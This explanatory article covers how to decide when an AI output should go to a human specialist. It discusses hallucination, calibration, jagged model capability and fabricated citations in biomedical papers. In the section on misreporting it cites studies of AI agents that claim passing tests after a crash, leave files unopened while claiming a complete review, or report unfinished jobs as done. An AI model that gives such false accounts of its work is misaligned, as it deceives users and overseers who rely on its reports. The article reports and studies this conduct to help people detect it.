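# Signals that an AI output should be escalated to a human specialist

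## What does it mean to escalate an AI output, and what counts as a signal?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to give useful replies (post-training). People use these models to look up facts, summarise documents and write software. A model that also uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps on its own is called an agent.

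Some AI outputs are wrong, and these usually read as well as the correct ones. Escalation means passing an output, or a decision based on it, to a human specialist instead of acting on it. A specialist is someone who knows the field well enough to judge the output's substance. Specialists are slow and expensive, which is much of the reason for using a model, so users need a way to identify the outputs that are worth a specialist's time.

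### Why fluent prose is weak evidence

Models rarely make mistakes in spelling, grammar or the layout of a journal reference, which follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of model error on this difference. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the correct format. Their theory also predicts a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

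Post-training could in principle replace such guesses with "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers optimise for the score.

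A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support. Some authors use the word only for falsehoods, but the wider sense is more useful to a reader, who can often discover that support is missing before learning whether the statement is true. Fabrication is a narrower term for presenting a source, a datum or a result that nobody found, measured or computed. Neither word implies a lie, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats the lack of intent to deceive as one difference between hallucination and most human misinformation.

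Good prose shows that the model has learned what good prose looks like, and it may even make errors harder to recognise. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a three-round study of chatbot answers, human evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who also runs the technical side of an AI company, calls the systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. The article adds that as hallucinations become rarer, people may stop checking, and the errors that remain are the convincing ones.

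### What a user can do with an output

In a hypothetical example, a hospital manager asks an AI agent to write a program that assigns billing codes to discharge letters, test it, and report on whether the hospital should use it. The report arrives the same afternoon. It cites a 2023 journal article for the claim that human coders make a mistake in one letter out of eight. A table shows the number of letters checked and the mean number of coding errors per letter for each of twelve wards. The report also gives a score of 94% for the program on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems with known answers).

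The manager could accept all this and install the program. She could check it herself, which works for the parts she can judge. She can look for the journal article in a library catalogue, but she can't tell whether the code for a particular hip fracture is right. Checking also takes time, sometimes as much as the model saved. She could ask the model again, reworded or not, which takes almost no effort and may expose a guess, though a second answer from the same model is hardly an independent opinion. She could drop the task and leave the coding as it is. Or she could escalate all or part of the output, for example by sending an experienced clinical coder only the table and a sample of the coded letters.

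In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) reduce escalation to a choice the model itself makes between implementing its prediction and escalating it. Escalating always costs some human labour. Implementing costs nothing if the prediction is right and more than the labour if it is wrong, so the decision depends on the probability of error and the ratio of the two costs. They point out that every action an agent takes implicitly contains this decision, because a tool call or a committed change is also a choice not to ask anyone. In their set-up the human's answer is correct by definition, so escalation always removes the error, whereas a real clinical coder might approve a wrong code.

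Whoever decides, the user or the model, needs an estimate of how likely this particular output is to be wrong.

### Signals as diagnostic tests

A signal is an observable feature of an output, or of how the model produced it, that is more common when the output is wrong. Examples are a citation that no catalogue lists and an answer that changes when the user asks the same question twice. Neither proves that the output is wrong, because the person checking the citation may have searched under a misspelt title, and a correct answer can come out in two versions. Like a medical test, a signal misses some cases and raises some false alarms, and nearly the same statistics can be used to judge it.

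Suppose auditors check 1,000 reports like the manager's and find 100 wrong. The base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone consults a signal, is 10%. Now suppose the signal "at least one citation cannot be found" appears in 60 of the 100 wrong reports and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it flags, is 60%. Its false-positive rate, the share of correct outputs that it flags, is 5%. (Doctors call the true-positive rate sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity.) The chance that a flagged report is wrong is a different number, which depends on both of these rates and the base rate.

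Many signals are scores rather than a yes or no. Ten repeated answers can disagree slightly or completely, for example, so someone has to choose how much disagreement counts as a warning. A lower threshold catches more wrong outputs but also flags more correct ones. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, a paper on medical tests, describes the standard way to show this tradeoff, which is to plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve. This area is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the test carries no diagnostic information.

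The AUROC has a second meaning that is easier to remember. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn sick person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. For model outputs, it is the probability that the signal scores a random wrong output above a random correct one. Suppose two wrong reports have disagreement scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct reports have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong report has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong report with a correct one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC summarizes the whole curve, but a user applies the signal at one threshold, which is a single point on that curve. A signal with a respectable AUROC can therefore still be of little use to a specialist who has time for very few false alarms.

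The same measure can be used to test how good a signal a reader's own impression is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them for the probability that the answer was right. The AUROC of these judgements was between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than chance. (Because people rated confidence rather than suspicion, the AUROC here is the share of pairs in which the correct answer received the higher rating.) The models' internal probabilities for their own answers reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they held information about correctness that the explanations failed to convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o,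 all old by now, and most of the participants had no expertise in the subjects. The second limitation makes the result more relevant to escalation, if anything, because a user without expertise is the one who has to decide whether to call an expert.

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that tasks on which an agent states 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Calibration is easy to confuse with separation, and Steyvers and Peters (2025) distinguish the two in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right four times out of five is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A model that states 99% for all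 its correct answers and 95% for all its wrong ones separates them perfectly, but it is badly calibrated if many are wrong. Steyvers and Peters give the example of GPT-3.5, which had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was still overconfident. For escalation, separation determines whether the right outputs go to the front of the specialist's queue. Calibration matters once somebody wants to weigh the stated probability against the consequences of a mistake.

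### Missing knowledge, unreliable use and misreporting

Two reports can contain the same false sentence for quite different reasons, and the reason bears on what the user should do next.

Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge or skill to answer. The birthday question is a case of missing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 showed a lack of skill when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and it answered 2 or 3 over ten trials. Asking the model again in such cases yields more guesses, so the answer has to come from a source, a different tool or a person.

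In other cases the model has the information it needs but applies it unreliably. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two cases in experiments on three small open models. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts, counted it as unknown if it never did, and excluded the rest. When they changed the wording around the question, the models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model and the change. Some changes were as mild as a request for factual, precise answers. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts.

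As models get larger, a greater share of their errors seems to come from failing to use knowledge they have, at least for encyclopedic facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when given the passage that led up to each one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 completed 95–98% of them. Yet when questioned about the facts out of context, without reasoning before the answer, the same models failed to recall 25–33%. A model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The test for recall was strict, since a model had to get a majority of its answers right on each of four questions, two of them reversed. Wikipedia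 is also one of the best-covered sources, so coverage of material such as hospital coding rules may be lower than 95%.

When a model probably has the relevant knowledge but uses it unreliably, it makes sense to rephrase the question or turn on extended reasoning before consulting a specialist. These steps waste time if the model lacks the knowledge, and a user who keeps asking until an answer sounds right may end up worse off than before. Users can't tell from a single wrong answer which problem they have. Considering how hard the task would be for a person doesn't help much either, because models have jagged capability, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses don't follow human ones. It seems reasonable to try one or two quick retries and then get an outside check.

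Misreporting is a different kind of failure, in which the agent makes a false statement about its own work. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports passing tests after the test program crashed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and false accounts of the agent's own actions make up 10.3% of the reports. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting the job as done. Misstated references make up only 0.8%, but these figures cover just the failures that users noticed and posted, and a bad reference is easy to miss.

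In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. Even under a lenient standard, where one distinctive line from a file was enough for it to count, agents left at least one file entirely unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the reader, either by claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%). These rates shouldn't be generalized far, because the study used only five scenarios, and the researchers designed them to demand thoroughness because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

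Competence offers no protection against false claims of a complete review, and the reason carries over beyond these tests. All the files fitted into every model's working memory, nothing was broken, and the agents could have opened the remaining files or admitted that they hadn't. In a follow-up with six of the models, the more capable ones were about as likely as the others to present a partial review as complete. A good record on a type of task shows what the model can do. To infer that an output is probably right, the user must also assume that the model did the task this time, and the only evidence for that may be the model's own report. In these tests, runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, against 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted to gaps missed still more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the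 review was unfinished.

An overclaimed result can still be correct, because Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by whether the reported work took place, not by its quality. But the manager has no grounds for relying on it. If her agent's benchmark run crashed and the agent made up the 94%, asking a clinical coder whether 94% is plausible won't reveal that. Someone has to open the log, look for the command that ran the benchmark and the output it produced, and rerun the benchmark if either is missing. The right specialist for that is probably a software engineer.

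## Why is it hard to tell from the task alone whether a model will fail?

The hospital manager could more simply sort tasks in advance, with one list of jobs that the agent may do unsupervised, such as summarising discharge letters, and another of jobs that always go to a specialist, such as assigning billing codes. These lists give a rough base rate for each kind of output. But they work as a rule for escalation only if outputs under one heading succeed and fail together, and if whoever writes the lists knows which tasks are hard for a model.

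Most people would judge whether a model will fail at a task by how hard the task is for a person. This works fairly well for predicting what people can do, since someone who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly read a clock. Machines show a different pattern, which *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces to Moravec's paradox, a 1988 observation that high-level reasoning takes a computer relatively little computation compared with perception. The paper adds that human skills are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population would count as smooth rather than jagged.

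A user also can't easily work out a model's weak spots from the structure of a task. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a network on an artificial task with two known layers, where the second builds on sums from the first. Learning the second layer gave the network only a patchy version of the first, which explained part of its failures. The researchers could discover this because they had built the task and knew which sums it required. With a large language model, people rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs or whether the model carries them out.

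### The consultant experiment

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants with GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. It was the most capable model available then but is now several generations old, so the results for any particular task are out of date.

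Each consultant went into one of two arms and first did a comparable task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. They had written both sets of tasks with BCG staff to be realistic and about equally complex, and had pretested them several times to make sure that one set was within GPT-4's abilities and the other was not.

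The 385 consultants in the first arm worked through 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to segmenting the market and writing a press release. Human graders scored the work on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 plus training, a gain of about 32% for the AI groups. Some online summaries of Dell'Acqua and colleagues still give 40%. Consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the weaker half improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%.

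In the second arm, 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They were given a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the right conclusion. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the notes. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 plus training. On average, the two AI groups were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI. (The journal version's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%.) The training didn't help, but the evidence that it did harm is weak, since the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level.

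A list with an entry for "market analysis and recommendations" would have classified both assignments the same way. Reading the finished work would not have corrected the mistake either, because graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, and this was true of both wrong and right recommendations. The consultants were trained for this kind of case. Why people with such training miss a model's errors is a separate problem, discussed later.

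The experiment has a serious limitation, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge: it included only one task outside the frontier, chosen because GPT-4 struggled with it. The 19 points therefore show how much harm a model can do on a task it can't handle, but not how common such tasks are. The researchers found out where the frontier lay by running the model on the tasks beforehand, but the consultants could not identify it by looking at the tasks, even though they knew this kind of work well.

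Business cases have since become easier for models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) put the same 615 questions to four OpenAI models released over about two years. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4. A stricter measure, which counts only complete answers, rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. A list of unsafe tasks from 2023 would therefore send specialists many tasks that a current model handles well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends using each new model to retest any finding that agents cannot do something. Tasks listed as safe need retesting too, because an upgraded model can fail at something the old one did well. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and in which accuracy fell when models spent more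 steps on reasoning.

### A number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose measuring how uneven a model is. For each task they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ, and compute a z-score, (x − μ)/σ. This is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They then clip the z-score to a fixed range:

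z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

With C = 3, a model that is 40 standard deviations better than people at multiplication gets a 3, so one freakish strength can't dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where m is their mean:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − m)² )

J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a uniformly terrible model is perfectly smooth. Its maximum is C.

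Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 problems. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

| | AIME 2025 | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
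| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is half of 1.99 + 1.02, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, so the distance shrank and J fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues present the calculation to illustrate the method, and it does not show that Gemini became smoother in general.

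Replacing one test is enough to reverse the trend. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* tests whether models can read analogue clocks. People get 90.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 28.9%. If the human standard deviation is 20 points or less, both models are more than three standard deviations below people, and both scores are clipped to −3. If clocks then replace the grid puzzles, the index rises from 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.64 for Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model improved at mathematics and the clipping hides its progress on clocks.

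The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from people who take the AIME, most of whom are very good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would presumably reach the cap of 3, which would make the indices 2.01 and 1.26.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have risen much higher since. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). This leaves the two-test index with little to measure. A model with full marks on both tests would get 2.50 on one and 1.57 on the other, giving it a J of 0.47. That unevenness would come entirely from how much people differ on the two tests. To track jaggedness over time, researchers need many tests that current models are far from saturating.

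Even a good index would describe the model as a whole. A z-score for "mathematics" is an average over problems, including some the model got wrong, so a reader can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is right.

### Why an overall score hides local failures

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of missing information. His model puts all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which nearby tasks have similar answers but distant ones can have very different answers. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points, on average λ per unit of length, and interpolates between them with straight lines.

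If a task lies between two neighboring known points, at distance a from one and b from the other, the expected squared error of the interpolated answer is ab/(a + b). The error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two of them. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2.

Users don't know where the points are and see only an overall measure of quality. Gans uses a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long to show why this measure can make the model look better than it is. An inspector who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The difference is larger when the points are scattered randomly, because the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap. The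 expected error is then 1/(3λ) instead of the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. A benchmark that drew its questions from the tasks users bring would avoid this bias, but it would still produce only an average.

Doubling the number of known points halves the expected error. It also halves every span of the bridge, to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. In Gans's model, a better AI is therefore more reliable overall but just as uneven relative to its own average.

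Gans sets the value of using the AI for a task at 1 minus the expected error divided by q, where q is the amount of error the user can tolerate, and the value of not using it at 0. A user who can't tell how reliable the AI is on a given task has to use it for all tasks or none, and should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). At exactly this threshold, the gains from good answers equal the losses from bad ones, so the user gains nothing overall. A user who knew the expected error of each task could use the AI only where it helps. According to Gans's formula, this user would gain about 0.34 per task at the same threshold, about a third of what a flawless AI would provide.

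The benefit of local information falls quickly as the AI improves. With four times as many known points, the user without local information gains 0.75, and seeing the gaps adds only about 0.002. If each error then does four times as much harm, both users' gains return to their original levels. So a signal of local reliability is most valuable when the stakes are high relative to the model's typical error. A hospital that bills from the output is closer to that situation than someone looking for ideas for a shoe. Real signals are noisy, and their benefit shrinks toward zero as the noise increases.

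Two simplifications make Gans's theoretical model too optimistic about upgrades and about what a signal has to detect. In it, adding known points never makes any answer worse, whereas real AI models sometimes regress. It also leaves out failures that happen very close to something an AI model knows. Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall some facts they have stored, and other failures depend only on how the user words the question.

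Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans argues that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many respects, as most real tasks do. Every new release also makes part of that experience obsolete.

### Failures on easy tasks in 2026

The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out by acting. People can solve all of its environments. In September 2026 OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to connect models to the puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score depends on both whether the model finishes and how few actions it takes. ARC Prize found that once a model understands how an environment works, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions even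 when they succeeded. Because a model tends either to solve a puzzle efficiently or to fail it, its average performance is a poor guide to how it will do on the next one.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with different connecting software, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models, but the gap between the two scores is more useful to users. The model and the puzzles were the same, so the improvement from patchy to almost perfect came from software that most users never see. A list of safe tasks would have to specify the model version and the surrounding software as well as the task.

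Models also have trouble operating an ordinary computer, though this weakness is less clear-cut. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Many people could do much of what such tests involve, but anyone could make a mistake in a 40-minute task.

Clock reading shows how small the difference can be between a task a model can do and one it fails. When ClockBench first appeared, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The best score on the later leaderboard is 39.4%, but the models on it date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post by synthsentience, found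 that models read a pointer almost perfectly if its tip reached the label and often failed if it stopped short. If this informal result holds up, "reading a dial" is too broad an entry for a list of tasks that models fail, and the list's writer would have to consider the length of the pointer.

### Is the profile becoming smoother?

Several findings suggest that it is hard to predict from the task alone whether a model will fail. Models have gone from below the human average to nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-1, and other well-known weaknesses have disappeared in the same way. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on a software-repair benchmark and a set of graduate-level science questions across 34 models from ten developers, so models that are better at one are usually better at the other. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns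 prior view* (2026) disputes the idea that capabilities arrive in "crashing waves", in which models go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Newer models are better at most things, which would produce a correlation like Amin's even if the gap between their strengths and weaknesses stayed the same. The relationship also varies fivefold between developers, and both benchmarks are close to what developers train for. Gradual progress would give users more warning, but a skill can improve gradually and still lag far behind the others.

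Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the other side in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They first tested models on an adapted version of a standard human intelligence test. Models such as GPT-4o scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory, but almost all scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. Because parts of the human test were too easy and others too hard to track progress, the researchers built a new test with nine subtests and 428 questions and gave it to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The newest model's odds of answering a question correctly were more than 50 times the oldest's.

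But the gains were uneven. Two of the subtests contained the same 39 algebra problems about balanced scales, once in words and once as pictures. Models nearly mastered the written version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. They also improved slowly on a subtest on identifying what was missing from an image, and a series of OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern in visual reasoning. This is much better evidence than a comparison of two benchmarks, because the study used nine subtests, two of which isolate the effect of the format. It covers only two model families and nothing newer than the spring of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limitation of the architecture, but acknowledge that the models may have seen too little suitable visual material in training.

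Training methods give some reason to expect new peaks in ability. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, argues that models "spike" in areas where a program can check their answers during training, such as mathematics and code. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but concede that it could be temporary if a sufficiently advanced system could find and repair its own weaknesses.

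On balance, models are getting better at almost everything, but there is little evidence that their performance is becoming more even across tasks. The manager can still run a smaller version of the BCG researchers' test by trying the agent on a sample of letters that a clinical coder has already coded. This would give her the current version's error rate on her own letters, but she would have to repeat the test after each update. Even if she knows that the agent gets 5% of the codes wrong, she still needs some feature of the individual outputs to identify which ones to send to the coder.

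## What does it mean when a factual claim cannot be traced to a source?

One such feature is a factual claim with nothing behind it. A claim is traceable if a reader can follow it to the source or computation it rests on. In the manager's report, the claim that human coders make a mistake in one letter out of eight comes with a reference to a 2023 journal article, so she can start by looking for the article. (Her table and the 94% score have to lead back to files instead of publications, which a later section covers.)

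### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes a reference one likely piece at a time. Suppose the manager's agent has just written the sentence about coders' mistakes. It might begin the reference with a surname that appears on many papers about clinical coding, then add a recent year and a title that resembles many real ones, such as "Accuracy of clinical coding in discharge letters". Each part is common in the training text, but which parts belong together is as arbitrary as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues asked about. The training text repeats the reference for a famous paper so often that the real reference is the most likely continuation, but for an obscure point the model may combine a real researcher, a fitting title and a plausible year into a paper that nobody wrote.

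The names in fabricated references are consistent with this account. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when the listed authors matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the researchers listed on comparable real references. A model has presumably seen the names of more published researchers more often.

Models seem to fabricate citations mainly when somebody asks for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models and included a control group of 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for citations, none of which contained a formal citation. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of medical references, describes the usual sequence in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*: an author asserts a fact and then asks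 an AI for a citation. The claim can't have come from the reference, because the author made it first. An app that Topaz was using to polish one of his papers inserted a fake reference, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

Fabricated references differ slightly from real ones. *How LLMs Cite* reports that they list fewer authors, 1.81 on average, and that a classifier using only the text of the reference reached an AUROC of 0.834 on references from models left out of its training. Agreement between models is another clue. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation, although obscure real papers would probably fail that check. For a single reference, searching for the title is simpler.

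### Existence, identity and support

Tracing a reference takes up to three tests, and it makes sense to do them in order because each takes more work than the one before.

The existence test checks whether the cited work exists. The manager searches for the exact title in a library catalogue and on Google Scholar. This catches made-up articles, but any real article passes, however irrelevant. The test also raises false alarms, for example when a web page has moved. In *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), between 2.1% and 15.5% of the citations from ten search-equipped models led to unreachable pages. One was the address of a genuine US climate assessment on a government site that had since closed. False passes are also becoming more common, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a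 growing number of such entries for publications that don't exist. The manager should therefore look for the article itself, or at least the publisher's page.

The identity test checks whether the work is the one described. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page. The existence test would miss a DOI in the manager's report that leads to a paper about surgical infections, or a title that belongs to a study from 2003. Either mismatch is a serious signal. A wrong page number or initial is a poor one, because people often make small mistakes in references. About one in four references in medical journals contains an error, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

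The support test checks whether the work backs up the claim. Suppose the manager finds the right article, but it gives one in eight as the share of individual codes that coders got wrong. If each letter needs four codes and the mistakes are independent, about 41% of letters contain at least one mistake (1 − (7/8)⁴). The report would then understate the human error rate by a factor of more than three, making the program look worse beside human coders than it should. This is misattribution, the use of a real number or source to support something it does not describe, and only someone who opens the article can catch it.

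A claim can pass all three tests and still be false, because a source can be wrong or out of date. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). The model said he was and cited an article on PayPal's website. The article was real, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

### How common fabricated references have become

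Topaz and colleagues published their audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2.47 million papers, dating from January 2023 to February 2026, in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP, their software used each reference's identifier to fetch the official record, then compared it with the reference printed in the citing paper. It could do this for 97.1 million of 126 million references. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit classed a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, or as a reference error if it appeared under a different identifier.

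This procedure identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The letter defines them as references "whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication", which leaves open whether anyone meant to deceive. The rate was about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In those seven weeks, one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference.

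The timing suggests that language models are responsible, but Topaz and colleagues could not establish the cause. They point out that models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. With that delay alone, the rise would have started in 2023, but it started in mid-2024, so authors must also have taken a while to start getting references from models. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest growth at about the same time, and suggest that it came with AI search and research assistants that generate citations automatically.

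Paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, are another possible explanation. The Lancet audit found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references among them. However, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which looks more like careless use of a model than wholesale fraud. Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap. Changes in which journals the archive indexes may also have contributed.

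Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, estimate a much larger number, 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. They searched for the titles of 111 million references, including those without identifiers. Even before language models existed, some references could not be matched because the software had misread the title or the source was obscure. The researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess, so their method estimates a total but does not determine whether any particular reference is fake.

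| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access PubMed Central | Three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
| Period of the headline figure | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2025, projected from data up to August |
| References included | Only those checkable through an identifier | With or without an identifier |
| What counts | Each reference missing from all four databases | The rise in unmatched references over the earlier baseline |
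| Result | 4,046 | 146,932 |

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, explain only part of the difference, because PubMed Central accounts for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025. That one-month estimate for PubMed Central is twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% of references, about twenty times the Lancet rate for the end of 2025, which is 0.013% at about 39 checked references per paper.

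The main reason is probably that the Lancet audit checked only references with identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could be included only if it carried one belonging to another article. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that the most blatant fakes are probably among the 23% of references that the audit left out. The audit's validation can't settle this. It found that 91% of the references the audit called fabricated really were, but Practical Neurology notes that it did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the audit caught.

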